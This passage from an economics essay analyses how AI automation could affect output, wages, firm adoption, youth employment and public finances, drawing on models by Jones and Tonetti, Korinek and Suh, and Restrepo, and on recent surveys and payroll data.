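The delay to 2045 hardly changes the area under the curve, but it lowers the 2033 ceiling on output from 20 times the original level to 12. That is still about nine times the ceiling on the late-jump path, so before 2035 the date when AI can do most tasks matters more than the date when it can do the last ones.

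This conclusion depends on people changing jobs. If nobody can change jobs and tasks can't replace one another, output stays the same on all four paths until AI can do the last task, and only that date matters. In practice some people can change jobs, probably more easily if automation takes ten years than if it takes two.

### Seventy years of automation

Jones and Tonetti used OpenAI's Deep Research tool to measure how fast automation has progressed. For each sector, the tool listed at least 100 tasks that existed in 1950 and that people could in principle do. It also estimated how far machines had taken over each task in each decade. In the US private business sector, the automated share rose from about a third in 1950 to 81% in 2023. Each year, machines took over about 1.7% of the tasks that people still did.

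The automation curve starts from the tasks people do today, so its denominator differs from that of Jones and Tonetti's list. The formula gives the same answer for both because it depends only on the proportion by which the share of tasks still done by people shrinks. If AI took over half of what people do now, that share on Jones and Tonetti's list would fall from 19% to 9.5%, and the ceiling would double.

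They estimate that machines' productivity at automated tasks has grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's productivity at theirs. Firms gained mostly by moving more tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. If they had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 and only used better machines for the old ones, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would have been lost. (Total factor productivity is the output a country gets from a given amount of labour and capital.)

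The estimates depend on a language model's judgement of how much of each task machines did in past years such as 1957. In the January version of their paper, Jones and Tonetti described this as the main weakness in their results. If automation was half as fast as estimated, machines' lead over people shrinks from 3.6 points to 0.1.

Their case that *σ* is well below 1 is stronger. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income going to computers and other information technology fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, that share would have grown as computing got cheaper. Instead, computing became so plentiful that an extra unit was worth very little.

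### Why growth speeds up slowly in the simulations

Jones and Tonetti also run two main versions of their model into the future, with research included. Research makes machines more productive, firms automate more tasks, and the extra output funds more research.

The first scenario continues the pattern of the private business sector. Growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be with steady growth. The model allows for three long-run outcomes: machines eventually do everything, a few tasks always need people, or the remaining share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. Growth eventually explodes if machines do everything and falls to a low rate if a few tasks always need people, but it looks the same in each case for the next 75 years.

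In the second version, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Shortly before 2060 income becomes infinite, unless some essential tasks always need people. (Infinite income is a sign that the model has stopped describing a real economy, but it does mean very fast growth in the years before.)

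Growth explodes if the feedback from research is strong enough. Jones and Tonetti measure it with a number, Φ. A 1% rise in total output pays for research that eventually raises output per person by Φ%, so Φ plays much the same role as *r* did for AI research. When the remaining share of tasks shrinks towards zero, it is roughly

Φ ≈ (people's own improvement + automation rate ÷ (1−*σ*)) ÷ initial growth of total output

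Φ is about 1 if people improve by 0.5% a year, the automation rate is 1.7%, *σ* = 0.3 and growth is 3%. It is about 2 if the automation rate is instead 4%, as in the computer industry. With that much feedback, a simple equation reaches infinity in 23 years. The full model takes about 40 years, because the tasks that people still do limit output and therefore the money for research.

The numbers have changed between versions. The January version projected that, with *σ* = 0.5, incomes in 2060 would be 19% higher than with steady growth. The March version reduced this to 13%. In May, Jones's slides in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) showed growth reaching 13% in the faster version, up from just under 10%.

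Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) considers this 13% far too low even for 2040, and expects at least 30%. It argues that general-purpose robots will match a typical person at physical work around the end of this decade, after which people will no longer be the weak links. Other limits, such as energy, would then constrain growth. Jones and Tonetti's data also end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from recent AI.

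The assumed speed of automation seems to matter more to the disagreement between economists and AI optimists than how seriously economists take weak links, to which Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, largely attributes it. If the remaining share of tasks shrinks by *x*% a year and there is enough capital, the bottleneck formula gives growth of about *x*/(1−*σ*)% a year. Raising *σ* from 0.2 to 0.5 makes growth 1.6 times as fast. On GATE's default curve, with effective compute growing twelvefold a year, AI goes from half of all tasks to 90% in under three years, so the remaining share shrinks at a rate of about 60% a year. That is 15 times as fast as in Jones and Tonetti's faster version.

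AI's ability to do the work wouldn't be enough to make output grow by 60% a year, because firms would first have to adopt AI and build the machines. But weak links slow growth in these simulations mainly because people keep doing the remaining tasks for decades. Someone who expects AI to take over nearly all of those tasks in the 2030s could accept the whole model and still forecast explosive growth.

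Bayesian Investor's argument is weakest on robots, because the post's evidence comes mostly from software and demonstrations of dexterity. That evidence doesn't show how soon robots will be cheap and numerous enough to replace people in physical work.

Weak links delay the benefits of AI more than its dangers. Jones points out that someone could hack the financial system or a virology lab with an AI that was superhuman only at software engineering. AI could therefore do great damage long before it could do most tasks.

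### When wages rise and when they fall

Under the bottleneck formula, workers gain a lot as long as AI can't do every task. AI's work is free and theirs is scarce, so they earn all of the income. With 90% of tasks automated and *σ* near 0, wages are ten times as high as before. Once AI takes over the last task, people's work is no longer scarce and the gain disappears.

When AI takes over part of a job, pay for that job can rise. Jones notes that there are more radiologists now than in 2016, when the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said we should stop training them, and that they earn more. Radiologists do more than read scans, so help with that task can make the rest of their time more valuable. Jones expects lower pay where AI can do the whole job, as with Uber drivers.

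Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb reach a similar conclusion in the paper summarised in Marginal Revolution's *O-Ring Automation* (2026). When AI does some of a job's tasks, the worker can concentrate on the others. Counting the tasks in a job that AI can do therefore overstates how many workers it will displace. They also find that a firm may have to automate several tasks together or none, so the amount of work firms automate could rise in jumps even if AI improves smoothly.

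In practice AI needs chips, power and, for physical tasks, robots, and wages can fall if these are scarce. Suppose an economy has 100 workers and enough machines to do the work of 400 more, and doing more of one task can't make up for doing less of another. The table shows output and wages, both set to 1 at the start, as machines become able to do more of the tasks.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage |
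|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 2 | 2 |
| just under 80% | 5 | 5 |
| 90% | 5 | 1 |
| 100% | 5 | 1 |

Up to 80%, there are more than enough machines for the tasks they can do. Spare machines earn nothing, and the workers, who do all the scarce tasks, earn everything. At 90% there are too few machines for all the tasks that they can do, so some people have to work alongside them. A worker then earns only what it costs to rent a machine that does the same work, because no firm would pay more. (The drop is so sudden because tasks can't replace one another at all in this example. With a higher *σ*, wages would fall more gradually.)

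To keep wages rising until machines could do 90% of tasks, the economy would need machines equivalent to 900 workers instead of 400, and for 99% it would need 9,900. Wages therefore depend on a race between automation and capital accumulation, as *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) describes it. If automation outpaces capital accumulation, wages can fall even while people are still needed for some tasks.

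The path decides how fast the machines have to multiply. In the example, wages keep rising until AI can do 90% of tasks only if the amount of work that machines can do grows by the following factors:

- on the early rise, about 2.4-fold a year for five years
- on the straight line, about 1.7-fold a year for eight years
- on the late jump, almost eightfold a year between the start of 2033 and late 2034.

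AI companies have more than doubled their computing power each year, so the first two rates are conceivable for desk work, though perhaps not for robots. The third would be very hard to reach for either. The late jump therefore has the lowest output before 2035 and the greatest risk of a sudden fall in wages.

### Whether full automation ever arrives

Korinek and Suh rank tasks by complexity, defined much as in GATE as the computing power needed to do them. Whether machines ever do all human tasks depends on whether those tasks have a maximum complexity.

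Suppose that every tenfold increase in computing lets machines do half of the tasks that people still do. The share left to people falls from 50% to 25%, then to 12.5%, and never reaches zero. Task complexity then follows a Pareto distribution. If computing grows at a steady rate, the remaining share shrinks by the same percentage every year, much as Jones and Tonetti find for the past 70 years. But if there is a most complex task, machines will be able to do every task by some definite date. GATE and Davidson's model both assume such a limit.

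*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) summarises the scenarios that Korinek and Suh build from these two cases.

| Scenario | Complexity of human tasks | Full automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | no upper limit | never | may rise forever |
| Baseline AGI | upper limit | within 20 years | collapse at full automation or earlier |
| Aggressive AGI | upper limit, with fewer very complex tasks | within five years | collapse at full automation or earlier |

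The model's figures of 20 and five years are the two ends of Hinton's forecast for AGI, so they are assumptions and add no evidence about when AGI will arrive.

Wages can recover if some tasks still require people. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* describes a case in which wages eventually rise above the return to capital and start growing again. In the example with 100 workers, this would happen if machines still couldn't do the last 10% of tasks once there were enough of them to do the work of more than 900 people. People who lost income during the transition might still wait many years for wages to recover.

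Korinek and Suh add that workers and owners of capital may all gain if automation also speeds up productivity growth, but that wages may fall further if production needs a resource in fixed supply, such as land.

The complexity of cognitive tasks seems more likely to be limited than endless, since a human brain performs only a finite amount of computation. But more computing power doesn't remove legal requirements for a human or customers' preference for one, so the economy could behave as though some tasks were infinitely complex.

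How much such tasks limit growth depends on whether growth requires them. In Jones and Tonetti's model, every task is essential. Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) instead divides work into bottleneck work, without which growth would stall, and supplementary work, which growth doesn't depend on. He starts at the point where AI could do all economically valuable work with enough computing. As computing expands, the economy automates all bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people.

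According to Fortune (2026), Restrepo thinks most human work will fall into the second group because it isn't important enough to be worth replacing. Computing power would go instead to more important problems, such as reducing existential risks. On this view, AI that could do everything except play professional sport or comfort a grieving family would lift growth almost as much as AI that could do everything. But a task such as maintaining power stations would hold growth back for as long as it needed people.

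In the long run, Restrepo's economy produces

output = productivity × (computing power + computing power needed to replace all human workers)

A worker earns what it would cost to do the same work with computing. If the available computing could do the work of 99 people for every human worker, people would earn 1% of total income. As computing grows, people's share of income approaches zero, but their wages do not fall toward zero.

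For workers, this result may differ less than it appears to from the collapse that Korinek and Suh describe. In the example with 100 workers, wages fall by 80% from their peak but end no lower than before the machines could do anything. In Restrepo's model too, average wages after AGI are higher than in an economy without it. People used to peak wages would still have lost most of their income. Because labour would earn such a small share of total income, most people's living standards would depend on who owned the computing power and how governments taxed it.

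### What economists expect

Most economists' forecasts are far below these ceilings. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth over the next decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who questioned some of his data choices, estimated 0.7 points a year. Jones and Tonetti cite both figures.

Acemoglu's estimate of less than 1% over ten years follows from assuming that AI would automate under 5% of tasks in that time. Even if AI did 5% of tasks at no cost, the bottleneck formula with *σ* near 0 would give only about 5% more output by the end of the decade. His lower figure implies that AI saves only a modest part of the cost of each task it does. If AI did half of all tasks at no cost by the end of the decade, output would double, adding about seven percentage points to annual growth.

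The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 159 experts and 401 members of the general public between October 2025 and February 2026. The experts were 69 economists, 52 specialists in AI industry and policy, and 38 superforecasters.

The survey asked for forecasts under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. In the rapid scenario, as Wladawsky-Berger (2026) describes it, AI systems surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The working paper's abstract uses "many" instead of "most", which could mean a much smaller share of tasks. Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance. Most respondents answered before the 2026 models came out, so they might give it a higher chance now.

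*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that, without assuming any scenario, the median respondent in every group expected US output to grow by 2.5% a year. Government agencies and private forecasters typically forecast 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. Wladawsky-Berger gives the economists' forecasts for the rapid scenario.

| Measure | 2025 | 2030, rapid progress | 2050, rapid progress |
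|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of output | 2.4% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Growth of total factor productivity | 1% | 2% | 2.5% |
| Share of adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 59% | 55% |
| Unemployment | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Share of wealth held by the richest tenth | 71.2% | 75% | 80% |

AI accounts for only part of the fall in participation. HRD's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force* reports that economists also expected a rate of 59.2% in 2050 with slow AI progress and 57.0% with moderate progress. Rapid progress lowers participation by only about four points compared with slow progress, and most of the rest of the fall probably reflects an ageing population.

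The forecasts vary widely around the medians. Under rapid progress, the participation forecasts for 2050 range from 45.5% at the 10th percentile to 61.0% at the 90th. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* explains that two economists who give rapid progress the same probability may hold radically different views about its effects. They disagree about how fast firms will adopt AI, whether new jobs will replace old ones and how governments will respond.

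In the rapid scenario, economists expect productivity growth in 2030 to be about one percentage point higher than in 2025, which is more than ten times the boost Acemoglu estimated. Much of the difference comes from the AI each forecast assumes. Acemoglu considered the effect of language models like those of 2024, while the rapid scenario assumes AI that outdoes people at a large share of all work, including physical work. Acemoglu also assumed small savings on each task and little effect on the pace of research.

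Even so, the economists' forecast for the rapid scenario is far closer to Acemoglu's than to the ceiling. Growth of 3.5% a year instead of 2.5% would make the US economy about 25% larger by 2050. The bottleneck formula with *σ* near 0 gives the same gain if free AI does a fifth of tasks. If AI could do at least half of all tasks by 2030, the economists' forecast would mean that in 2050 firms were using it for at most 40% of what it could do in 2030, or that its cost cancelled much of the gain.

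## From ability to use: adoption, jobs and time to prepare

Many economists who expect only modest growth even from very capable AI probably assume that firms will adopt it slowly. The share of work that AI actually does can't exceed the share it could do, shown by the automation curve, and is now far below it. Jobs, tax revenue and public budgets depend on how much work AI actually does.

### Why firms use less AI than they could

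Suppose AI could settle nine out of ten claims at an insurance company. The insurer would still have to connect it to old records, write down what only experienced staff know, satisfy the regulator, decide who pays when the AI wrongly refuses a claim, and keep the cost of running and checking it below the clerks' pay. A delay at any of these steps could hold up all the work the AI could do.

Such obstacles may already affect who uses AI. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues surveyed about 25,100 US workers between December 2024 and March 2026 for *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (2026). People whose tasks suit language models used AI more. But office and administrative staff used it less than expected from their tasks, and managers used it more than expected. The researchers suggest that laws, workplace norms and workers' preferences may explain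 the difference.

Even when workers do use AI, much of the gain can disappear before it reaches a customer. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same calendar week one year earlier. (Many developers who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately, so they would make a poor comparison.)

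Tools that complete code as the developer types raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. The table shows the effect of all three kinds of tool at each stage of making software.

| Stage | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
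| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Requests to merge changes | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

People still have to review the changes and decide when a program is ready. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort at the next stage, so extra code does little to make up for a shortage of reviewers. That is close to the lower of the two values that Jones and Tonetti used for the whole economy. Customers may be a bottleneck too. New apps have become more common in three of the four app marketplaces studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of the four.

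Developers chose when to adopt the tools, and some may have done so just as they started a busy project. The researchers reduced this problem by matching developers on their activity over the previous 12 weeks and by running the same test on coding tools without AI. Counting releases misses any increase in what each release contains, and the study leaves out software that firms write for their own use. The gain in useful software could therefore be larger than 30%, though it is unlikely to be close to the increase in code.

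### How long the gap could last

In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander defines the diffusion gap as the time between when AI *could* do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and when it *does* at least half of them. He gives a 25% chance that the gap will be under three years and a 50% chance that it will be under ten. He gives no 75% figure because he thinks other changes will have made the idea of diffusion obsolete by then.

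Alexander starts from the personal computer, which by his account took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them. AI has so far spread faster than the PC in nearly every way, including the growth of AI companies' revenue, so he estimates ten years for AI. That may be too short, because a PC counts as adopted once an employee uses it, while the gap he is estimating closes only when AI does half of the jobs.

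The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who describe AI as a "normal technology", expect a longer wait. They argue that people, organisations and laws change slowly however fast the technology improves, so the largest economic effects will take decades. Electric power is the usual precedent. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they redesigned the whole factory around it, which took decades.

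Alexander replies that capable AI could organise its own adoption. Firms that bought computers also needed an IT department, security experts and special software, but AI able to do 90% of knowledge work could start connecting itself to a firm's systems the day after the firm bought it, and could even train the staff. Alexander also gives even odds that within four years of reaching that level, AI will be clearly smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. In most of the futures he imagines, that happens before firms have finished adopting the earlier, human-level AI.

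This reply is convincing for integration and untidy records, because connecting systems and tidying records are themselves knowledge work. It is much weaker for licences and liability, because an AI can't grant itself permission to sign a medical report. Alexander largely agrees, since regulation accounts for almost all of the probability he puts on gaps longer than ten years. But he notes that regulation has delayed even Waymo's driverless cars by only about five years, and he expects success in unregulated jobs to persuade regulators elsewhere. If he is right, AI might take over much clerical work within a few years of being able to do it, while professional tasks that a person has to sign off might take considerably longer.

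The length of the gap also depends on the path. Suppose firms always take eight years to hand half of the work to AI once it could do that half. On the early rise, one of the three invented paths to 2035, AI does half of the work in 2036, five years after it could do 90%. On the late jump, it does half in late 2041, seven years after it could do 90%. The gap is shorter on the early rise because AI could do half of the work three years before it could do 90%, compared with one year before on the late jump.

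### How much work AI does now

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they have used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. The share answering yes rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 25.0% at the start of November 2026, according to the table in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Willison (2026) calculates in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that the share among firms with at least 250 employees averaged 40.7% over the six surveys up to early October.

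Older Census figures look much lower partly because, until November 2025, the Bureau asked only about AI used in producing goods or services. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that adoption by this measure rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. When the Bureau broadened the question, the figure rose to about 18% without any sudden change in what firms were doing.

In October 2026 the Bureau changed the wording again because President Trump had ordered federal agencies to rename AI. The survey now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note giving the old name. In the first results with the new wording, the share of firms answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. Nobody has shown that the new name caused the rise, but it makes the two newest readings harder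 to compare with the earlier ones.

While the wording stayed the same, adoption rose by 7.3 percentage points in ten and a half months. At that pace, half of US firms will use AI by late 2029, or by about the start of 2029 if the log-odds keep rising steadily instead. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, expects slightly slower growth, from 20.3% of firms in its member countries in 2025 to about 45% by the end of the decade, according to Kommersant's *ИИ играет по-крупному* (2026).

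Other surveys give much higher figures because they ask different people about different things:

- The finance platform Ramp found that 56.8% of its business customers paid for AI in October 2026, Inc. Russia reports. These customers tend to use more digital tools than other firms. As the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) points out, the index also misses free tools and AI features built into other software.
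- Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but 32% when they weighted firms by employment, because large firms use it more.
- In a Goldman Sachs survey of small businesses from its own training programme, 86% used AI, but only 18% of those users had fully integrated it into their core operations, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026).

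All these figures count any firm that uses AI, however little work it does there. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of the firms using AI did so in three or fewer business functions. Spending is even more uneven. The median firm on Ramp spends $16.32 per employee a month on AI, while the median among the top 1% of spenders is about $10,200. According to Ramp's chief economist, 1% of the firms on Ramp account for 80% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from them all.

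Working hours give a better idea of the total. Hartley and colleagues found that between 35% and 40% of US workers used generative AI at work in late 2025, and that the median user spent five hours a week using it. If 37% of workers used it for five hours of a 40-hour week, AI would be in use for about 5% of all working time. This is a rough guide to how much work AI does, since an agent may finish a person's day of work in ten minutes, while a poor answer may save no time. The share has probably grown since.

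Frequent users think AI could already do much more. For its June 2026 Economic Index, Anthropic asked about 9,700 Claude users what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own. A third chose 30–60%, another 14% chose 60–90% and about 4% chose nearly everything, according to The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work*. The title overstates the result, since half of users put the share at 30% or more. Nearly six in ten chose a higher range for 12 months later, and over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks by then.

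Anthropic found that users' estimates were systematically higher than the share of each occupation's tasks that people are already seen doing with Claude, and lower than the share that a language model could do in theory. Part of the gap between the estimates and observed use comes from the sample. About 30% of the respondents had computer or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US workers, and people who rarely use Claude were left out. The answers are also opinions, and users with at least 15 years' experience put the share about ten points lower than beginners did, perhaps because they know more about the parts of the job that AI can't do.

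### What has happened to jobs so far

AI has not caused widespread job losses, but firms seem to be hiring fewer young people for work that AI does well. The best-known evidence comes from ADP, a US payroll company. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed a fixed set of firms with 3.5 to 5 million employees from January 2021 to June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups by how far language models could do or speed up their tasks.

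Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as it did in the other three groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025.

Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The declines are largest in occupations where people tend to hand tasks to AI, while employment is flat or rising where they mainly use it to help with their work.

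Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for each occupation's education level, and exposed and unexposed jobs had diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. It is also larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. In a summary of the paper, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they add that estimates that control for changes in each firm's overall hiring show a gap in the same direction but have become more sensitive to the choice of method.

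Remote work is a rival explanation for the fall in junior hiring. Firms may, for instance, find it harder to train beginners at a distance. In *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany (2026) describe a study by Lambert and Schindler, who found that jobs exposed to AI can often be done from home. When they considered both factors, the link between AI and the fall in junior hiring weakened. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also control for remote work, partly with Lambert and Schindler's data, and still find a gap. But if the same occupations score high on both measures, comparing occupations can't cleanly separate the two causes.

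Rost and Stephany also report that Fairlie and Wu found no significant relative rise in unemployment among recent US college graduates. This is evidence against a general collapse in graduates' prospects, but it doesn't contradict the payroll data. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a café job is counted as employed, even though payroll data would show one fewer young programmer.

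Hartley and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with a large effect on hiring. They compared occupations with different exposure to AI before and after generative AI spread, and found no statistically significant change in job postings or layoffs. But their estimates cover workers of all ages, so a fall in hiring among 22- to 25-year-olds could be too small to show up in the total.

Most firms report that AI has not changed how many people they employ. In the Census survey of November 2025 to February 2026, 95.7% of firms said AI had made no difference to their employment over the previous six months, 2.3% said it had increased it and 2.0% said it had reduced it, according to Tabarrok. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment over the past three years, and on average the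 executives expected AI to cut it by 0.7% over the next three.

These answers mostly describe firms that use little AI. Bonney and colleagues found that firms using AI across more functions were more likely to report cutting jobs because of it, so AI's effect on jobs may grow as firms use more of what it can do. That effect would probably appear in hiring first. In a survey of small US businesses, PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* (2026) found that firms were about four times as likely to skip a hire as to lay someone off.

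Managers' plans also depend on the kind of work. Rost and Stephany asked managers at 1,435 German firms to imagine a lasting need for extra staff, and described the tasks at random as standardised or complex. Managers who read about complex tasks were 0.54 points less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI instead of hiring a beginner. Before the experiment, the managers had said they expected AI to reduce their hiring of experienced workers over the next two years, and of beginners even more. An AI that improves at tasks requiring judgement could therefore affect many more jobs than one that only gets faster at routine work.

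### What each path would leave time for

Matthias Mertens, who led the MIT study that found gradual gains, told Murray that governments, firms and workers have "a window to adapt". The tests support his view that AI's abilities are improving gradually, but they can't show how quickly firms will adopt AI or whether anyone will use the time to prepare.

The next table shows how adoption affects two of the invented paths to 2035. It assumes that AI does 3% of all tasks at the start of 2026, and that each year firms hand over a fixed fraction of the tasks that AI could do at the start of that year but that people still do.

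| Path | Fraction handed over each year | Work done by AI at the start of 2030 | AI does half of all tasks | Largest rise in one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early rise | a quarter | 31% | 2031 | 12 points |
| Late jump | a quarter | 10% | 2036 | 18 points |
| Early rise | three quarters | 58% | 2029 | 19 points |
| Late jump | three quarters | 14% | 2035 | 38 points |

If firms adopt AI slowly, even a late jump in ability reaches the labour market over many years. If they adopt it quickly, the same jump leads to AI taking over more than a third of all tasks in a single year. Fast adoption also seems more likely with the late jump, because by the time firms had a large backlog of tasks to hand over, AI might be able to manage the change itself. The early rise leaves fewer years before AI does half of the work, but people can see the change as it happens.

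If AI is behind the gap, the payroll data suggest how the first years of a gradual rise might affect entry-level hiring. The rest of this paragraph is reasoning from that point. A firm can shrink without dismissing anyone if its need for staff falls no faster than people leave. Suppose 12% of a firm's staff leave each year, its output stays the same, and AI takes over its work at the same pace as in the whole economy. In the slower version of the early rise, the firm could manage until the end of 2028 by not replacing some of the people who leave, and young people looking for their first job would be hurt most. From 2029, AI would take over more than 12% of the remaining work each year, rising to about a fifth by 2031, so the firm would also have to dismiss experienced workers. In the fast late jump, it could avoid dismissals until 2034, when AI would take over 38% of the remaining work in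 a single year.

The early rise could also create a shortage of experts. Rost and Stephany ask how firms will develop experienced workers if AI does the tasks beginners used to learn from. If AI takes until 2045 to learn the last tenth of tasks, firms will need experienced people until then while training very few new ones.

*Retraining* works best when people can see which jobs will last. This argument, too, rests on reasoning. In the slow version of the late jump, a student who starts a four-year accounting degree in 2030 sees AI doing only a tenth of all work. She graduates in 2034, the year AI goes from being able to do 60% of tasks to all of them. In the early rise she would have more warning, but retraining could still fail, because someone who leaves a job that AI can do in 2028 may train for one that it can do by 2031.

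AI's effect on tax revenue depends on how much output grows and how governments tax profits. The Tech Policy Press opinion piece *Generative AI's Productivity Myth* argues that tax income would have to grow fast enough to offset large layoffs. Suppose a government taxes wages at 30% and profits at 20%, and wages make up 60% of national income and profits the other 40%. Revenue is then 26% of national income. If AI moves ten percentage points of national income from wages to profits, revenue falls to 25%, and the economy has to be 4% larger to bring in the same amount.

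AI that displaced so many workers would probably raise output by more than 4%, so total revenue might not fall. Programmes funded by taxes on wages could still run short. A payroll tax provides most of the money for US Social Security, for example, so its income would fall even if companies paid more tax on their profits. An early rise would give legislators several years to find another source of money, while a late jump might give them only one or two budgets.

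*Social insurance* faces a similar timing problem. Most US states pay unemployment benefits for at most 26 weeks, which suits people who are between jobs but not people whose occupation has disappeared. A late jump with fast adoption would bring a sudden wave of claims just as payroll tax revenue fell. In the first years of an early rise, many of the people affected would be young and might never have held a job long enough to qualify for benefits, so a country could have a serious problem before claims rose much.

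The strongest objection to Mertens's optimism is that governments might respond faster to a late jump than to an early rise. When effects are small and economists disagree about their cause, legislators can wait for next year's figures. A sudden shock is harder to ignore. In March 2020, within weeks of the pandemic closing workplaces, the US Congress added $600 a week to unemployment benefits. But governments can increase cash payments much faster than they can build training programmes or change what universities teach, so a quick response to a late jump would leave much of the damage in place.

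Some evidence suggests that political attention could come before large job losses. The average US worker already puts their chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20%, according to Hartley and colleagues, and those who use AI at work put it at 25%. Public worry can push governments to act, though it doesn't ensure useful policies.

Governments could also commit in advance to act when a measure crosses a threshold. The US already extends unemployment benefits automatically in states where unemployment rises far enough. The unemployment rate would be a poor trigger for the effects of AI seen so far, because a graduate working in a café counts as employed. Employment of young people in exposed occupations would be better, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues now update that figure every month. But a government would first have to find out why the gap is so much smaller in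 national surveys than in ADP's records.
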